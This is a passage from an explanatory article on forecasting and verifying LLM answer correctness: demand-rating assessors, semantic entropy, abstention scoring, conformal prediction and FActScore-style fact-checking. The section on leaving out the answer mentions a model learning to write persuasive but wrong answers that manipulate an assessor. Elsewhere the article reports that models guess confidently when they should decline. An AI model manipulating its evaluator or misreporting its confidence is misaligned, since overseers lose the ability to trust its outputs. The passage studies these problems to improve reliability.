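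The best pairs had fairly large predictably valid regions at a required accuracy of 80 percent. That is a modest achievement, because the most accurate model was already right on 75 percent of the questions. At 90 percent the regions shrank drastically, and above 95 percent they almost disappeared for every assessor. The best pairs at one level were not always the best at another.

On BIG-Bench Hard the regions were smaller again, and different pairs performed best. A company that chose an assessor based on its results on exam questions could therefore find that another assessor works better on the company's own tasks.

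These results show the limits of simple assessors more than those of prediction itself. Embeddings mainly capture a question's topic, so two questions about the same chemical reaction may get similar embeddings even if one requires a definition and the other a long calculation. ADeLe is designed to measure that difference directly.

### Rating what a question demands

ADeLe starts with 18 rubrics, which are written scales from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high demand). Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text and modelling other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural sciences and everyday customs. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. For example, an exercise with ten easy sums requires more work than one with a single easy sum, but no more mathematical skill.

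A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. For a multiple-choice question with four options it is 75 percent.

Each level of a rubric has a description and three examples. In a classic psychology test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look might rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues tried to make a given level equally hard on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten should be able to solve a level 2 question, one in a hundred a level 3 question, and one in a thousand a level 4 question. The researchers have not yet checked these proportions against real populations.

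GPT-4o then rates every question on every rubric. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's average agreement with their consensus was 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. The people who designed the rubrics may apply them more consistently than outsiders would, so this check is weaker than one with independent raters.

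The researchers next give a model all the questions and work out its ability on each scale. For natural sciences, for example, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the natural science demand. They fit a falling curve to the share of right answers at each level, and the model's ability is the level at which it has a 50 percent chance of success. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, so it should do well at level 2 and fail more often than not at level 5. The curve resembles the one in item response theory, but the levels come from the rubrics, so adding or removing other models doesn't change a model's ability.

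Comparing a model's profile with a benchmark's demands can explain seemingly contradictory results on benchmarks that all supposedly test reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative, 4.3 in logical and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K question demands only 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model scored 90.5 percent. On OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, it scored 13.3 percent. It scored only 59.1 percent on GPQA, a science exam that demands less reasoning than the easy version of OlymMATH but much more scientific knowledge.

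A user could make a rough guess by comparing the model's profile with a new question's ratings. For its main results, however, ADeLe uses an assessor whose only input is the question's 19 numbers. The assessor is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the logical demand is above 3. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate forest on each model's results, so each forest's predictions reflect that model's strengths and weaknesses, even though the profile is not an input.

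### How accurate were the predictions?

The full test covered 15 models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Accuracy ranged from 10.2 percent for Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model, to 84.3 percent for o1.

Zhou and colleagues compared the forest with two other assessors: a forest that used the average embedding of the words in a question, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model they trained to predict success from the full text.

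They measured calibration by sorting the predictions into ten bins, such as 80 to 90 percent, and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap, with more weight given to bins that hold more predictions. An error of 0.01 means the predictions were off by about one percentage point on average.

The paper's preprint (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) contains the detailed figures. Each cell in the table shows the AUROC followed by the calibration error, averaged over the 15 models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones.

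| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training data | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings discriminated no better than the trained Llama, but they were better calibrated. Training with them took about four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama. Their advantage in discrimination appeared on new tasks and grew on new benchmarks, where the embeddings did slightly worse than chance. Always forecasting the model's average accuracy gives an AUROC of 0.5 in every row and is well calibrated only on familiar material.

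The results on new benchmarks matter most to a user with an unfamiliar kind of question, and they vary by model. For GPT-4o, the AUROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, which reasons at length before answering, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The other reasoning models also had large drops. This is a concern because most leading models now reason in this way.

On familiar tasks, the predictions could change which answers a user accepts. GPT-4o answered 71 percent of the questions correctly, so a user who needed a 90 percent chance of a correct answer and knew only this average would accept none. The calibration plots in the supplement show that the assessor gave 5,615 of the 16,108 questions at least a 90 percent chance of a correct answer. These probabilities were accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points on average, so a user who had them could accept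 about 35 percent of the answers.

### Easy benchmarks and hard ones

Part of the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o comes from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4o was right on 98.9 percent of the questions in Date Arithmetic and 27.2 percent of those in ChemLLMBench, a chemistry test. Based on the published scores for the 20 benchmarks, an assessor that only recognised which benchmark a question came from and predicted GPT-4o's average score on it would have an AUROC of about 0.81 if the benchmarks were all the same size. The demand ratings therefore improve on this assessor by much less than they improve on a flat forecast.

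For a user whose questions are all of one kind, such as a lawyer who asks only about contracts, discrimination could be much weaker than 0.88. This may be one reason PredictaBoard's figures on MMLU-Pro were so much lower, since all its test questions there came from a single benchmark. But nobody has an average to look up for a new benchmark, so predicting that its questions will be hard is useful in itself.

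The questions were also cleaner than those people usually ask. Zhou and colleagues started with 21,996 and removed more than a quarter, mainly because GPT-4o rated them as ambiguous, subjective or wrongly labelled, or because two language models disagreed on whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly. They had already left out tasks that require long answers or have several valid ones. These exclusions were reasonable, because wrong marks would have distorted the test, but they mean that the results don't cover a vague request for advice, or a report in which some claims are right and others wrong.

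### One probability for many similar questions

A predicted probability of 80 percent describes a group of questions with similar ratings, so the reference class problem remains. ADeLe offers a well-tested way to choose the class, but it can't distinguish between questions that differ in ways the ratings miss. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two very similar phrasings of a question would typically get the same ratings, even if a model answers only one correctly.

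This matters because near-identical questions can have very different success rates, as in Kelly and colleagues' group of four spatial questions. If an assessor rated all four alike, its best estimate for each would be about an 80 percent chance of success. That would be correct on average for the group, but far too high for the question most models failed and too low for the other three.

Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect ratings. If a model answers a question correctly on seven runs out of ten, the best possible prediction for that question is a 70 percent chance of success. A user who asks it twice and gets one right answer and one wrong answer will see the same 70 percent beside both.

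### Why leave out the answer?

In PredictaBoard, Pacchiardi and colleagues don't let an assessor read the model's answer, although it may use the model's internal activity as the model reads the question. They give three reasons. First, people don't have the correct answer in real use, and an assessor that never reads the model's answer can't come to depend on comparing the two. Second, a model may learn to write persuasive but wrong answers, which could manipulate an assessor that read them. Third, predicting success without the answer lets people avoid running the model on questions it will probably fail.

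A confident tone or a long list of citations can sway a person or another model judging an answer, but it can't affect a prediction made before the answer exists. An early prediction can also prevent a harmful action that a check of the output might catch too late.

The amount of compute saved depends on the assessor. PredictaBoard's simple assessors use almost no compute, but ADeLe needs a language model to rate the question on each of its rubrics. For a short question, this may take more compute than having the model being tested answer it.

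A user who already has an answer, however, gains nothing by ignoring it. Suppose the assessor gives a question an 85 percent chance of success. The user then checks the answer in a way that catches 80 percent of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5 percent of right ones. If the answer passes, the chance that it is right becomes

(0.85 × 0.95) / (0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.20) = 0.96

If it fails, the chance is

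(0.85 × 0.05) / (0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.80) = 0.26

Before the check, a user who needed a 95 percent chance of a correct answer would have declined both answers, and one who needed 80 percent would have accepted both. The assessor's probability is a useful starting point, because an answer that passes the same check is less likely to be correct if the model usually gets the question wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues say their framework could be extended to programs that read the output.

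### When the model changes

An assessor learns from the results of one version of a model, and those results go out of date when a company replaces that version. An assessor trained on GPT-4o's results would predict an average success rate of about 71 percent on ADeLe's questions, which is 13 points too low for o1. Someone who used it for o1 would decline many answers that they should have accepted. If an update makes a model worse at some tasks, users may instead accept answers that they should have declined.

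Updating ADeLe's assessor for a new model is fairly simple because the questions keep their ratings. The model only has to answer them, and the forest then trains in seconds. Zhou and colleagues also made a shorter set of 6,179 questions that gives similar ability profiles. A company can update the assessor for each release, but ordinary users would have to rely on someone else to publish the predictions, and they may not know when the model behind a product has changed.

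Success is harder to predict for stronger models. The set has very few good questions at level 5 or above, and o1 already got most of the questions right. Today's leading models would probably make far fewer mistakes, so an assessor would have few to learn from, and faulty answer keys would account for a larger share of the apparent mistakes. The 2025 preprint proposes a second rubric that would divide questions now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+.

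## Confidence scores: what a threshold can promise about one answer

An assessor predicts success from the question alone. The answering model also produces evidence about its answer: the probabilities it gives to words, the confidence it states when asked, and whether it gives the same answer when the question is repeated. A company can turn any of these into a confidence score and withhold every answer that scores below a threshold. Users need to know how often the answers above the threshold are right, and whether that rate applies to their question.

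### Three signals

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, explain the three signals using the question of who directed *Fight Club*. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher did, and it may reply "75%". The researcher can also ask the original question 100 times. If 95 answers name Fincher, the model's confidence is about 95 percent. Finally, the researcher can ask whether the statement "Fincher directed Fight Club" is true or false and look up the probability the model gives to the word "True".

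A confidence score of 75 percent is useful if about 75 percent of the answers with that score are right. This is true whether or not the score measures anything like a belief, which Keeling and Street doubt.

Token probabilities require almost no extra computation, since a model computes them anyway, but they measure how likely a particular wording is, not whether the answer is true. A 50-word answer in which every word has a probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about 0.00001. If a true answer can be phrased in many ways, its probability is also split among them.

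It is easy to get any chatbot to state how confident it is in an answer. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) asked three models from 2024 to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. On 250 questions about logical fallacies, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gave all their answers a score of 100, although roughly a third were wrong. GPT-4o's scores were more informative on 187 questions about causes. It was right 80 percent of the time when its score was at least 95, and 60 percent of the time when its score was lower.

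They also asked the models to think again, reasoning that a confident model would keep its answer. After a plain request to think carefully, Mistral Large 2 kept 13 percent of its answers about causes. When they made the request after the question about confidence and explained that all models are asked to double-check, it kept 98 percent. A measure that depends so heavily on the wording of the request can't support a threshold.

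### Semantic entropy, step by step

Agreement among repeated answers is hard to measure because two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) addressed this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

One of their questions asks which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is the mutant KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes named a different mutant, G12D. The numbers below are invented.

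First, the program asks the model the question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. Next, it compares the answers in pairs. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "KRAS G12C" and "Sotorasib targets the G12C mutant of KRAS" therefore go together. Farquhar and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5, make these judgments. Finally, the program calculates the entropy of the groups, where p is the share of answers in a group:

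semantic entropy = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all groups)

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p × log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.442 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| EGFR, another protein | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.295 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.3 bits. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 3.32 if they all meant different things. Comparing only the wording could also give 3.32 for ten paraphrases of the same correct answer.

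This version of the method counts answers, so it works with any chatbot. Another version, which weights each answer by its token probabilities, performed about equally well. Both depend on grouping the answers sensibly. In one case the program put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into separate groups, so it treated the model as uncertain about when a television service had started.

Semantic entropy is measured for a question, so it is the same whichever answer a user received. In the example, it is 1.3 bits whether the user was told G12C or EGFR. A user who has an answer learns more from the share of samples that agree with it, which is 60 percent for G12C and 10 percent for EGFR.

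In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models and five sets of questions, on subjects such as trivia, biology and school mathematics. Its average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a predictor trained on the model's internal activity. The predictor did worse when the questions came from a different set than its training questions.

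### Agreement in newer models

A simple version of the idea also works on large commercial models. Kalai and colleagues tried a safeguard on GPT-5 that withholds an answer if two attempts disagree. It had similar effects on three other leading models of early 2026. The figures below are calculated from their published scores on the same short factual questions.

| Model | Wrong answers, % of all questions | With the safeguard | Right when it answered, % | With the safeguard |
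|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28 | 9 | 72 | 87 |
| Grok 4 | 47 | 15 | 51 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 20 | 55 | 63 |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's and Grok 4's errors and a third of Claude Opus 4.5's. But even when Claude Opus 4.5's two attempts agreed, the answer was wrong more than a third of the time. Someone who needs an 80 percent chance of a right answer could accept only Gemini 3 Pro's answers.

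Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested agreement among eight answers on smaller open models. One of them, Qwen3-8B, can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. On a set of competition mathematics problems, agreement among its answers had an AUROC of 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without. On four other sets, the AUROC fell to 0.805 with reasoning and 0.869 without.

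Multiple-choice questions are harder for any such signal. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) found that semantic entropy was close to chance on two sets of questions with four options. This is partly because a model can guess correctly, and no confidence score can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi calculates the effect for Gemma 3 12B, which was right on 38.6 percent of a set of hard science questions. If it guesses at random whenever it doesn't have the answer, it has the answer to only 18 percent of the questions, and 53 percent of its right answers are lucky guesses. Even a perfect confidence score would then have an AUROC of only 0.735, compared with the 0.605 that agreement reached.

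A threshold chosen for one model may also be wrong for another. Althoubi trained a program to combine six signals into a probability. When the program was trained on Gemma 3 models and applied to Olmo 3 models, its probabilities were off by 34 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for a program trained on Olmo 3. The program trained on Gemma 3 still ranked answers fairly well. A company that switches models could therefore keep its scoring method but would need to set a new threshold.

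### Errors that a model repeats

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Semantic entropy easily catches this kind of error, where the answers vary, but it can't catch a false date that the model gives every time.

Farquhar and colleagues made the same distinction. They designed their method for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and warned that it doesn't help when a model has learned something false or reasons badly in a systematic way. A model can learn common misconceptions, for example, because its training text repeats them. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite such misconceptions. The wrong answers varied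 slightly more than the right ones, but the difference was too small to be of much use.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied repeated errors directly, calling an error self-consistent if fifteen further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on others. This result follows almost by definition, since they selected errors on which the samples agreed. The decline in other signals is more informative. The AUROC of token probabilities fell from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63, and that of the models' own judgments of whether their answers were true also fell.

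Among nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors. Self-consistent errors may therefore make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes as models improve.

Reasoning at length seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives four wrong answers, three of them "12" and one "15", then 3 of the 6 pairs match, or 50 percent. For Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, the rate was 38 percent without reasoning and 51 percent with it. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across two models and five sets of questions.

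The models were also right more often with reasoning. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 37 to 14 percent. A user of a reasoning model will therefore see fewer wrong answers, but the model is more likely to repeat a wrong answer on a second attempt.

Checking an answer with a different model can help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the answer, and trained a small program on the internal activity of both models to detect such errors. This raised the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors on science questions from 0.73 to 0.83, even though the program was trained on trivia questions. Today's best models may share more errors, as did the two OpenAI models that failed the same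 Leipzig questions.

### Why models guess

Even if models can produce useful signals of their own uncertainty, they rarely decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this is partly because benchmarks usually score only accuracy. Under that scoring, a model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that answers "I don't know" has none. Guessing is therefore always at least slightly better, however unsure the model is. Developers choose training methods and models partly by benchmark scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

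The 2025 paper reviews ten influential benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. An unhelpful reply should get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors should get 5 or 6, so admitting ignorance may still score lower than making something up.

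A model with higher accuracy can be less reliable when it answers. In a SimpleQA test by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent of the questions correctly and 76.8 percent incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. When GPT-5-mini did answer, it was right 43 percent of the time, about twice as often as o4-mini.

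It is less clear how much of the problem is due to scoring. Most of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote it, and a developer can penalise errors in its own training however public benchmarks are scored. The experiment with four leading models does support the argument about incentives. The safeguard reduced all four models' errors but also lowered their accuracy, so a company that cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. But the experiment can't show that models trained under a different scoring rule would guess less.

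### A penalty that fits the threshold

The paper's remedy is to tell the model in the question how confident it should be before it answers. With a confidence target t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 version misprints it as 2.) As with a user deciding whether to accept an answer, answering pays only if p, the chance of being right, is above t. The average score for answering is

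(p − t)/(1 − t)

At a threshold of t = 0.75, a model that is 80 percent likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70 percent likely to be right loses 0.2.

| Chance of being right | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
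| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some school and university entrance exams have long used such penalties. The new element is that the model is told the penalty and can adjust to it, so one benchmark can test its behaviour at several levels of risk. A good model would guess freely at t = 0 and answer only when nearly certain at t = 0.9.

Four leading models of early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, declined more often when the target was higher, but not often enough. At targets of 75 and 90 percent, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so each would have done better by never answering. A user who writes "answer only if you are 90 percent sure" therefore shouldn't assume that the answers they get are 90 percent likely to be right.

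Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question. A model that did well when the penalty for errors was stated might still misjudge how much an error matters in an ordinary conversation.

### Current scores with a penalty for errors

At least one prominent benchmark now penalises errors. AA-Omniscience, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions about fields such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a confidence target of 50 percent. At its launch in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

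In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 percent. The improvement is larger than it looks, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy. The two figures imply that the model is wrong on about 12 percent of the questions, so roughly 87 percent of its answers are right. That is enough for a user who needs 80 percent of answers to be right, but not 90 percent. With a penalty of 9 points per error, the same responses would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than never answering. The model might answer fewer questions if it were told the penalty was higher.

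The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did *not* get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4 percent, and a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest, 8 percent. The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 imply a rate of about 57 percent. A model with a low rate usually declines when it would otherwise be wrong, but most of the answers it does give can still be false. For example, a model that is right on 5 percent of questions and has a hallucination rate of 8 percent is wrong on 0.08 × 95 = 7.6 percent of questions, so it gives more wrong answers than right ones.

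Models vary widely in their willingness to decline. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions they should have had trouble answering, such as questions about invented people, events after their training or details missing from a supplied document. The models scored from 0.31 to 0.81 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines restraint with the calibration of stated confidence. Nearly all of them could find information in a document when it was there, so basic reading ability doesn't explain the gap. Models that declined more often did not reliably state better-calibrated confidence when they answered. The test excluded responses that used extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to models in reasoning modes.

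### Conformal prediction

The thresholds so far have all relied on an accurate confidence score. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, can set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate even if the score is poor. It needs calibration cases, which are questions where someone has already checked the model's answers.

Suppose a company has 99 checked answers and wants to show users a wrong answer at most 10 percent of the time. It gives each calibration case an error score. If the answer was wrong, the error score is the model's confidence in it, and if the answer was right, the error score is 0. The company then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses this rule to find the cut-off:

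position of the cut-off = (number of cases + 1) × (1 − error limit), rounded up

Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. The company then shows an answer only if the model's confidence is above the cut-off.

Suppose 69 of the 99 answers were right and 30 were wrong. The right answers all score 0, so the 90th lowest score is the 21st lowest among the wrong answers. If the model's confidence in that answer was 0.83, the company shows only answers with confidence above 0.83. Nine of the 30 wrong answers were above that level.

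The proof starts by adding the new question to the 99 old ones, to make 100 cases. If the new case is no different in kind from the others, its error score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 10 percent chance of being among the highest 10. A wrong answer gets past the cut-off only if its score is among the highest 10, so the chance of this is at most 10 percent.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. This holds if the old and new questions are random draws from the same source and the model stays the same. The guarantee would be valid even if the confidence scores were random numbers. With random scores and a model that is wrong 30 percent of the time, the company would show about a third of the answers, and 30 percent of those would be wrong. Better confidence scores let the company show more answers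 with the same guarantee.

Researchers have adapted the method to language models in several ways. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use agreement among samples to decide when a model should decline to answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, shorten an answer by removing its least certain claims. Each calibration answer's error score is the lowest cut-off that would have removed all its false claims. They could promise that 80 to 90 percent of the shortened answers would contain no errors, while keeping most of the original text.

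Removing one step from a mathematical argument may leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles et al., 2025) presents a method that keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps it depends on. At a factuality target of 90 percent, the method kept at least 80 percent of the original claims.

### What the 10 percent refers to

The guarantee limits the wrong answers the company shows as a share of all questions, not as a share of the answers shown. Suppose 49 of the 99 calibration answers scored above the cut-off, and 40 of those were right and 9 wrong. The 9 errors are 9 percent of all questions but 18 percent of the answers shown. Passing the cut-off is therefore not enough for a user who needs a 90 percent chance that an answer is right.

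Other versions of the method control the share of errors among accepted answers. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) presents one that selects outputs from a batch so that, on average, at most a chosen share of those selected are bad. This guarantee is closer to what a user needs, but it is still an average over many outputs.

The 10 percent is also an average over possible calibration sets. A company has only one set, which may by chance contain unusually easy or hard questions. With 99 cases, the true error rate for a particular cut-off is typically about 3 points above or below 10 percent. More cases reduce this variation. A limit of 10 percent requires at least 9 calibration cases and a limit of 1 percent at least 99, because with fewer cases the position given by the rule would be beyond the end of the list.

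If users start asking different kinds of questions, or the company updates the model, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds. *SConU* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this by testing each new question and declining any that look too different from the calibration cases. Such a test can detect only differences that affect the score it examines. For example, a question about an unfamiliar subject would look easy if the model gave the same false answer every time.

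Finally, the guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all questions. In the example of the thousand questions, a company that showed every answer would meet a 10 percent limit exactly, even though 42 percent of the answers to rare questions were wrong. Someone asking about a rare topic would want a conditional guarantee, which holds for questions like theirs or, ideally, for their exact question.

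### Why no method can guarantee every answer

*Conditional Validity of Inductive Conformal Predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Foygel Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, 2021) prove that no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual input without further assumptions. Both results concern methods that predict a range for an unknown number, such as a patient's blood pressure. A method that guarantees 90 percent coverage for every possible patient, whatever the pattern in the data, must give ranges that are infinitely wide on average for almost every patient.

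The same reasoning applies to accepting answers. Suppose the model is confident in its answer to a question, and it was right on all the similar questions in the calibration set. In one possible world, it is right on this question too. In another, everything else is the same, but the model is always wrong on this question and on a few nearly identical ones, which together make up a millionth of all questions.

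A set of 99 calibration cases would miss that tiny group 99.99 percent of the time, so the company's data would almost certainly look the same in both worlds. Its method must therefore treat the question the same way in both. Because the guarantee must also hold in the second world, where every answer to this question is wrong, the method can show the answer at most about 10 percent of the time. We can imagine such a world for any question, so the method must withhold about nine answers in ten on every question, however good the evidence. The company could do the same without any data by showing one answer in ten at random.

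The argument assumes that any exact question is very rare. If thousands of users ask the same question, a company can check the model's answers to it and measure the error rate. The proof also covers only guarantees that must hold for every possible pattern of errors. It doesn't show that a model's confidence is uninformative, or that nobody can estimate the chance that a particular answer is right. But such an estimate has to rest on an assumption about how the question resembles others, and the calibration data can't fully test that assumption.

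### Guarantees for groups of questions

The simplest partial remedy is to divide questions into groups and calibrate each group separately. A company could collect 99 checked answers to common questions and 99 to rare ones, then calculate a cut-off for each group. The cut-off for rare questions would be higher, and a person asking one would have a guarantee that applies to rare questions as a group. Ten groups of this size would require 990 checked answers, and the company has to define the groups before it looks at the results.

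Separate calibration is awkward when groups overlap, as with a question that is both about tax law and written in Portuguese. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, developed a method that sets the cut-off according to all the groups a question belongs to, so the guarantee holds within each group. The guarantee doesn't cover Portuguese questions on tax law as a group unless the company lists that combination as its own group.

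Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) applied this approach to language models in *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods*, using biographies and medical questions. They trained the confidence score so that the system would remove fewer true claims. They also let the promised probability vary, because a strict limit can force a system to remove most of an answer. On a difficult subject, a system could keep most of its reply and tell the user that the reply has, say, a 70 percent chance of being free of errors instead of 90 percent. A user with little at stake may well prefer the longer reply with the weaker guarantee.

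A company can also keep the error rate at 10 percent or less in every group that makes up at least 5 percent of questions, without listing the groups, by setting the overall limit at 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 percent. A very high average score limits errors in large groups in the same way. The company would need at least 199 calibration cases and might have to withhold most answers. Foygel Barber and colleagues showed that no method can do much better unless it restricts which groups count.

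Using smaller groups of questions makes the promise more specific, but it still applies to a group rather than to a single question. A company could treat Kelly and colleagues' four near-identical spatial questions as one group and keep its promise for that group, even if users who asked the hardest question got a wrong answer most of the time.

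## Fact-checking an answer claim by claim

Fact-checking compares each statement in a finished answer with outside sources to show which date or name is wrong. A confidence score can indicate only that the answer as a whole may be wrong.

Claim-by-claim checking is most needed for long answers because they are rarely all right or all wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked ChatGPT for biographies and found about 4.4 facts per sentence. In 40 percent of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some of the facts but not others. They therefore judged each answer one claim at a time.

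Their program, FActScore, first splits an answer into short claims that each contain one piece of information. It then retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia page and uses a language model to check whether the passages support each claim. In 2024 Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which searches Google instead, five times per claim by default. SAFE also rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question.

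### A biography of five claims

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won the chemistry prize in 1910. She died in France in 1934." A checker could split this answer into separate claims and check each one.

| Claim after splitting | Rewritten to stand alone | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw | (no change) | A biography describes her schooling in Warsaw | Supported |
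| She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | The Nobel records list her with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel | Supported |
| She won the chemistry prize in 1910 | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910 | The Nobel records list her for 1911 and Otto Wallach for 1910 | Not supported |
| She died in France | Marie Curie died in France | A biography places her death in the French Alps | Supported |
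| She died in 1934 | Marie Curie died in 1934 | The same biography gives July 1934 | Supported |

The biography scores 4 out of 5, or 80 percent. The verdict on the third claim is more useful to a reader, who can now correct 1910 to 1911.

The score depends on how the program splits the text. If the program had listed "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize" as a sixth claim, the same biography would have scored 83 percent.

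### FActScore, SAFE and human raters

Min and colleagues first checked claims by hand. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers about $4 per biography to compare every claim with Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5 percent of the claims from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 58.3 percent from ChatGPT and 71.5 percent from the search engine Perplexity. ChatGPT's figure fell from 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure. Models have improved a great deal since. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* used the same 183 names in 2025 and found that about 94 percent of the claims in GPT-4o's 100-word biographies were right, although its checker could also use Google.

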